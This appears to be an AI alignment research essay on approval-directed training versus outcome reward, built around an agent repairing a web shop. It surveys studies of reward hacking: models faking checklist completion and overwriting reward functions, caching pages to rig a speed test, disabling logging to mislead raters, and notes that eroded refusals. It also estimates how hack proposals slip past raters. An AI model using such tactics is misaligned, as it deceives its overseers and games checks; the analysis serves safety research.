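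With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge and the humans agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. A copy of the judge that hadn't seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so the repeated exchange had inflated the judge's scores. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were rising towards the end.

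A model can also discover deliberate cheating this way. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) gave models tasks in which cheating was the only way to earn a high reward. In one, the model had to edit a checklist so that unfinished research looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, and GPT-4o did it in 0.2% of attempts. The researchers then showed each model its low reward, asked it to reflect and let it try again with the earlier attempts still in its input, without changing its weights. GPT-4o-mini cheated in 2% of these runs, and the rate for the other models rose to as much as 97%. More capable models generally found the cheat sooner and more often.

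These tasks were unusually tempting because honest work could never earn a high reward. In an ordinary repair, an agent that gets a low score might respond by doing better work. But some outages have no solution that the agent can find, and if it is told to keep trying until the speed test passes, it is in much the same position.

Training can also reinforce cheating that a model discovers during an episode. After McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts from a series of such tasks, it overwrote its own reward function in a new task, though very rarely. This happened in two of three training runs that allowed retries and in none of the runs without them.

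Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares how training, selecting among several outputs and revising a lasting prompt can each exploit an evaluator's mistakes. An agent that writes twenty repair plans and submits the one its checker scores highest is optimising for that score, even if it never learns from the result. According to Wahi, a method's vulnerability depends on which of the evaluator's mistakes it can reach, as well as how far it moves the model from its original behaviour.

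#### Misleading test results

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the observation is wrong. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that a correct program would fail both. At each attempt, the models received one failed test, which might be correct or false, and could change only their program, not the tests. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models from 2025.

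Every model solved fewer problems as the attempts continued. GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy a false test, then change it back when a correct one failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it had improved over successive attempts when the tests were correct. The models rarely wrote the false answer directly into their programs. For most of them, the most common error was reinterpreting the problem until the false test seemed right.

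Myopic training didn't prevent this. The researchers used GPT-5 to count such errors, and its classifications matched theirs in 47 of 50 examples. After training, the count rose from 61 to 196 for the DeepSeek model and from 229 to 855 for the Qwen model. That training included an initial stage on single programs and a stage on partial episodes, neither of which rewarded the models for satisfying false tests. The models probably learned to trust test results because the ones shown during training were reliable.

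### Whether approving each retry is enough

If a rater scores every retry, many of these hacks should become less common. A rater who sees that the agent edited a checklist without doing the work can give that step a low score, and training will discourage such edits. Only the rater's approval affects the agent's weights, so training doesn't reward a higher checklist score in itself.

However, training changes habits and doesn't block a particular step. After training, an agent may still see a score and try to raise it in a situation that no rater has judged. The developers could require approval before the agent carries out each retry, but the rater then becomes another score to optimise against. Suppose the agent proposes a different version of a hack each time, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the rater. If the rater's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20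 proposals gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Limiting retries and examining each proposal more carefully after a rejection both reduce this risk. Real errors are also less independent, because a rater who understands the hack will reject every version, while one who doesn't may accept the first.

The small changes that Chen and colleagues observed would be harder to catch. The agent writes each new program in response to a real message about a failed test, and a rater who reads only that message may approve the change. To reject it, the rater has to remember the original problem and consider that the test might be wrong.

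Earlier examples showed that the rater needs the agent's history to judge whether a step fits what the agent has found. But in the essay experiment, Pan and colleagues found the largest errors when the judge and the writer shared the same record of earlier rounds. The experiment used copies of one model as writer and judge, so the effect may be weaker for a human rater or a different model. A possible compromise is to give one rater the full history and another only the original request, the raw observations and the proposed step, without earlier scores or the agent's arguments. If the two disagree, someone should look more closely at the step.

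Developers can also hide scores that the agent doesn't need. To repair the shop, the agent has to know which pages are slow, but not what number will end the episode. A separate, hidden test run from a customer's connection would be harder to pass without helping customers. But if the result of that test affects the approval for earlier steps, it becomes outcome reward.

### When an early step distorts later observations

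A step may change what the agent and the rater see for the rest of the episode. Suppose detailed logs have filled the disk, and the agent proposes turning off most of the logging. The rater considers this a reasonable way to save space and gives it 0.8. From then on, the log is nearly empty, and both may take this as a sign that the shop is healthy.

In the earlier example of an unreliable log, an agent that took a write error as the sign of a full disk, and otherwise renewed the certificate, made the right repair 86% of the time. If logging is off, the log never contains an error, so an agent that still trusts it will lower the probability of a full disk from 60% to about 16% and renew the certificate every time. It will be right in only 40% of outages, compared with 60% for the best guess without a log. If the agent and rater remember that logging is off, the empty log is not evidence either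 way, and the probability stays at 60%.

When the rater scores steps in advance, later mistakes don't raise the score for turning off the logging, so training doesn't teach the agent to turn it off in order to mislead the rater. But the step still earned 0.8 for its apparent merits, and nothing later in the episode will lower that score. Training also rewards the wrong repairs that follow, since they look right to a rater who trusts the empty log.

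Watching the whole episode could help or make matters worse. A rater who sees that customers are still complaining may realise the log is misleading and mark down the earlier step, but one who sees only a clean log may raise the score further. If the developers reward a low number of logged errors, ordinary reinforcement learning will strengthen the decision to turn off logging whenever it reduces that number.

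A more direct protection is to check important findings against a source the agent hasn't changed, such as the hosting provider's measurements. The agent can propose this check, and the rater can approve it without knowing whether the log is wrong.

Agents can also learn to trust observations less. Chen and colleagues added false test results to some of the partial episodes used in training, while the hidden tests that determined the reward stayed correct. Errors caused by misleading feedback fell from 855 to 85 in the Qwen model and from 196 to 119 in the DeepSeek model. On problems with false tests, the Qwen model improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over successive attempts, whereas without this training it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. It did slightly worse on the standard benchmark, apparently because it had also become more reluctant to act on correct feedback. A rater could try to teach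 the same caution through step approval, but would have to detect the false observations, which the hidden tests did automatically.

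## Carrying lessons from one episode to the next

When an episode ends, everything the agent observed drops out of its input. At the next outage, under step approval, the agent therefore tries repair X first again, no matter how often X has failed. The lesson lasts only if someone stores it, which developers can do in written notes, in the rater's memory or in the network's weights. The choice affects how much information about outcomes gets into training.

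### Written notes

The agent or another model can write down what the agent learned in one episode, and the developers can add this text to the input of later episodes without changing the weights. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early version of this method. After a failed attempt, a language model wrote a short account of what went wrong, and the agent read up to three of these accounts before trying again.

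The feedback behind these notes varied by task. In simulated household tasks, a simple rule made the agent reflect if it kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or if it took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, 22 percentage points more than an agent without notes. In programming, the model wrote its own tests and solved 91% of problems on a standard benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4. For questions about Wikipedia articles, a program checked each answer against the correct one and gave the agent the result, which is outcome information. The household rule only detected that the agent was stuck. In all three cases the agent retried the same task, so the results don't show whether its notes would help with a new one.

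Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Context Engineering*, 2025) tested notes on new tasks. In their method, ACE, one copy of a model attempts a task, a second looks for lessons in the record of the attempt, and a third adds them to a list of short entries. Adding entries works better than rewriting the whole text. Under an earlier method, a model rewrote its notes after every task and once cut them from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

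The table shows the percentage of test tasks that DeepSeek-V3.1 got right after ACE had written notes on separate training tasks. AppWorld is a set of simulated applications, such as email, that the agent operates by writing code.

| Test | No notes | Notes written without correct answers | Notes written with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Financial calculations | 67.5 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
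| Labelling items in financial reports | 70.7 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

In AppWorld, the notes written without correct answers relied on ordinary observations, such as whether code had run or failed, and produced 14.8 points of the 17-point gain. In the labelling task, nothing in the environment shows whether a label is right, so notes without answers hardly helped. When the model wrote them during the test, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Notes can therefore carry over a lot without correct answers, but only if the agent has observed something useful.

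Zhang and colleagues also found that the stronger GPT-5.1 improved from 54.2% to 61.3% on the easier part of AppWorld without using correct answers. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also improves the procedure for writing notes. It reached higher accuracy than ACE on its training tasks with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts.

Under step approval, such notes, like a log, inform later steps without changing the scores of earlier ones, and the rater has to read them too. Outcomes have more influence if developers keep only the notes that work. ACE counts how often each entry helped or did harm, and it can filter out harmful ones. In the web shop, a note that recommends storing a copy of the home page for the speed test would consistently count as helpful. Selecting notes by results can therefore preserve a multi-step hack without changing the weights. However, people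 can read and delete the note, which is much harder to do with behavior stored in the weights.

### A rater who reads old logs

The rater can also learn from earlier outages. In the earlier example, the rater was 90% confident that repair X works 80% of the time rather than 20%, and one failure lowered that confidence to 69%. A second failure lowers it to 36%, which puts X's expected chance of success at about 42%. If the rater gives repair Y a 50% chance of success, Y now looks better, and the agent will learn to try it first. The rater still scores every step before seeing its result.

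Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, discussed this kind of learning in the comments on an essay about reward engineering. A commenter asked why an overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that these regularities in what works may be very important to how people act intelligently. An overseer that gives all such actions low scores makes the agent less capable.

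The commenter then suggested that the overseer could see from experience that an action works, and could look at past training data if necessary. Christiano replied that accepting the argument "well it worked, didn't it?" brings back the original problem. The agent may know something the overseer doesn't, such as why an action that looked good wasn't. The overseer also might not learn as much from the data as the agent did. Christiano concluded that overseers need to be able to reason that similar actions worked before, but that this reasoning can bring back the dangers of hindsight even if nobody rates an action after seeing its result.

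Suppose the rater in the web shop example reads the logs of 50 old repairs. In ten of them, the agent stored a copy of the home page for the speed test, and the shop passed the test every time. The rater used to give this step 0.3 and now gives it 0.9, still before seeing the result. The theorem by Farquhar and colleagues still holds within each episode, because the agent gains nothing today from what a rater will read next month. But past results now determine which steps training reinforces, so training rewards rigging the test after a delay.

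The commenter objected that people who make their own decisions run the same risk. Someone defending a computer network might try several measures, one of which happens to disable the attack detector. The detector then reports no attacks, so the person uses that measure more often. Christiano had said that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they are lucky or run a very powerful search.

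I think the important difference is the amount of search. Suppose one in a thousand possible measures disables the detector. Someone who tries ten has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a training process that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. An agent trained on step approval has no incentive to look for such measures, so its early logs should contain few of them. But once a rater approves one, training makes it more common, and later logs will contain more evidence that it "works".

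### A mechanism or a correlation

The danger depends on what the rater learns from the logs. "The disk fills up because nothing deletes old files" describes a mechanism. The rater can check it by seeing whether disk use rises steadily between outages, and can tell where it doesn't apply, such as on a server that stores no files. "The shop passes after the agent stores a copy" is only a correlation with success. The rater can check whether the copy made the shop faster by looking at the hosting provider's measurements, which would show that pages don't load any faster for customers.

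Language models often copy such correlations from their notes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained records of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Reassurance may help anxious patients, but anyone who understands why can see that it won't treat a gunshot wound.

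The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the 60% doesn't show how often the problem occurs in normal use. In another experiment, an agent wrote its own notes over three rounds of fixing software bugs. With these notes in its input, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, although its weights hadn't changed.

A rater who accepts only lessons explained by a mechanism would avoid many of these mistakes, but would also miss real patterns that nobody can explain, such as one repair working 82% of the time and another 80%. Medicine partly solves this problem with randomised trials, which can justify using a drug before anyone knows how it works, because chance decides who gets it and the researchers measure something that matters to patients. A company could similarly choose at random between two repairs that the rater already considers acceptable, then count customer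 complaints a week later. This still uses outcomes, and a bad measure would still mislead the rater. But it compares only two options, both of which people understand, so it leaves much less room for an unexpected hack than a search over everything the agent might do.

### Imitating successful episodes

Developers often store lessons in the weights by collecting many episodes, discarding the failures and training the model to imitate the rest. Davis and Recht show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) that this is a form of outcome reward, although it looks like ordinary learning from examples.

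Let π(τ) be the probability that the model produces a particular episode τ, and p the probability that an episode succeeds. Then p is the sum of π(τ) over all successful episodes, and its gradient is

∇p = Σ ∇π(τ) = Σ π(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)

where the sums include only successes. Dividing by p gives

∇ log p = Σ [π(τ) / p] · ∇ log π(τ)

The fraction π(τ)/p is the probability of τ among successful episodes. The right-hand side is therefore the average update from imitating successes, and the left-hand side is the direction that raises the logarithm of the success rate fastest. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure raises p itself.

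On a single task, imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning push the model's weights in the same direction. Across several tasks, imitation gives relatively more weight to those the model rarely solves. The ratio of imitation's weight to reinforcement learning's is eight times as large for a task the model solves 10% of the time as for one it solves 80% of the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result and bases a training method on it, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weighting.

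Davis and Recht analyse single answers, but their result also applies to episodes with many steps. The environment's responses don't depend on the weights, so ∇ log π(τ) is the sum of the gradients for the agent's own steps. Outcome credit therefore reinforces every step in a successful episode equally, including the first look at the log.

The equivalence is exact only if the current model produces new episodes for each update. For a fixed collection from an older model, the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x gives

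p_new ≥ p_old + Σ π_old(τ) · log [π_new(τ) / π_old(τ)]

again summing over successes. Imitating the stored successes raises the right-hand side, and so raises a minimum for the new success rate. This minimum becomes less informative as the new model moves away from the old one. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes the idea that imitation optimises a loose lower bound of this kind to Qin and Springenberg. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise describes discarding failures as imitation weighted by reward, and lists several well-known methods that do this.

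Developers could instead keep every step that the rater approved in advance, whatever happened afterwards. The table compares the two filters on three invented episodes from the web shop. A step counts as approved if it scores at least 0.7.

| Step | Score in advance | Kept if approved | Kept if the episode succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A: read the log, which shows a full disk | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
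| Episode A: delete old files, and the shop recovers | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Episode B: read the log, which is empty | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Episode B: restart the server, and the shop stays slow | 0.4 | No | No |
| Episode C: store a copy for the speed test | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Episode C: close the case after the shop passes | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The same mathematics applies to imitating approved steps, with approval of a step in place of success of an episode. The agent can still learn to impress the rater, but it won't learn the rigging in episode C. It also won't learn from the success of the repair in episode A.

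Combining the filters as a check on quality, by keeping only approved steps from successful episodes, would bring back outcome credit. It would also drop the sensible look at the log in episode B. A hack would have to look acceptable at every step, but training would favour the acceptable sequences that raise the measured result. To keep outcomes out, developers also have to train on approved steps from failed episodes.

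### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that notes can't hold every lesson, so developers can't leave the weights alone after the initial training. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean something like what happens to a person over twenty years in a career. The person collects facts and also develops new ways of thinking that build on one another.

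Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict the moves of another network while that network learns an Atari game over a million rounds. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep improving as the other network would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes accepts that a frozen network can imitate a few updates this way, but not millions.

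This conflicts with the usual reading of algorithm distillation, in which Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the histories of reinforcement learners. Byrnes thinks such transformers may have learned the teacher's strategies instead of learning how to discover new ones. He suggests ending the teacher's record before the teacher becomes good at the task, then checking whether the transformer still finds better strategies. He knows of no study showing that it does.

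In another thought experiment, developers train a language model on text without any linear algebra, then put linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes predicts, though nobody has tested it, that the model couldn't solve difficult problems that go beyond the books. The model produces each word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Because the concepts build on each other, it would have to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, all within those layers. Notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of them from scratch for every new word. A student who studies the same books for months can understand her own notes because her brain has changed.

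One commenter replied that writing removes the limit on the number of layers, because the model can work out one idea, write a clear explanation of it and use that explanation to work out the next. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations. The commenter thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit it better than a textbook's, though perhaps very inefficiently.

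The strongest evidence against Byrnes is probably how well models with fixed weights handle long tasks. Another commenter pointed out that ten years ago, the same argument might have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of expert work on an unfamiliar program, which involves some learning. Byrnes replied that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do such work by recombining what it already knows. That may be true, but it makes the claim harder to test, since one can describe almost any success as recombination. Byrnes also cited mathematicians' view that language models hadn't produced useful new concepts. AI models have since proved famous open conjectures, which makes that view weaker evidence for his argument, although a proof doesn't always need a new concept.

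The gains from ACE are weaker evidence because its notes mostly explain how to use particular tools and apply particular rules, in terms the model already understands. Most lessons from the web shop are similar. For example, "Try Y before X" needs no new concept, so a note can convey it even if Byrnes is right.

Byrnes's argument matters more for research projects that develop their own concepts over months or years, because the rater has a similar problem there. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026), he imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A rater who doesn't know what this means can't judge the plan. To keep training the agent on step approval, the rater would have to learn the new concepts about as fast as the agent does.
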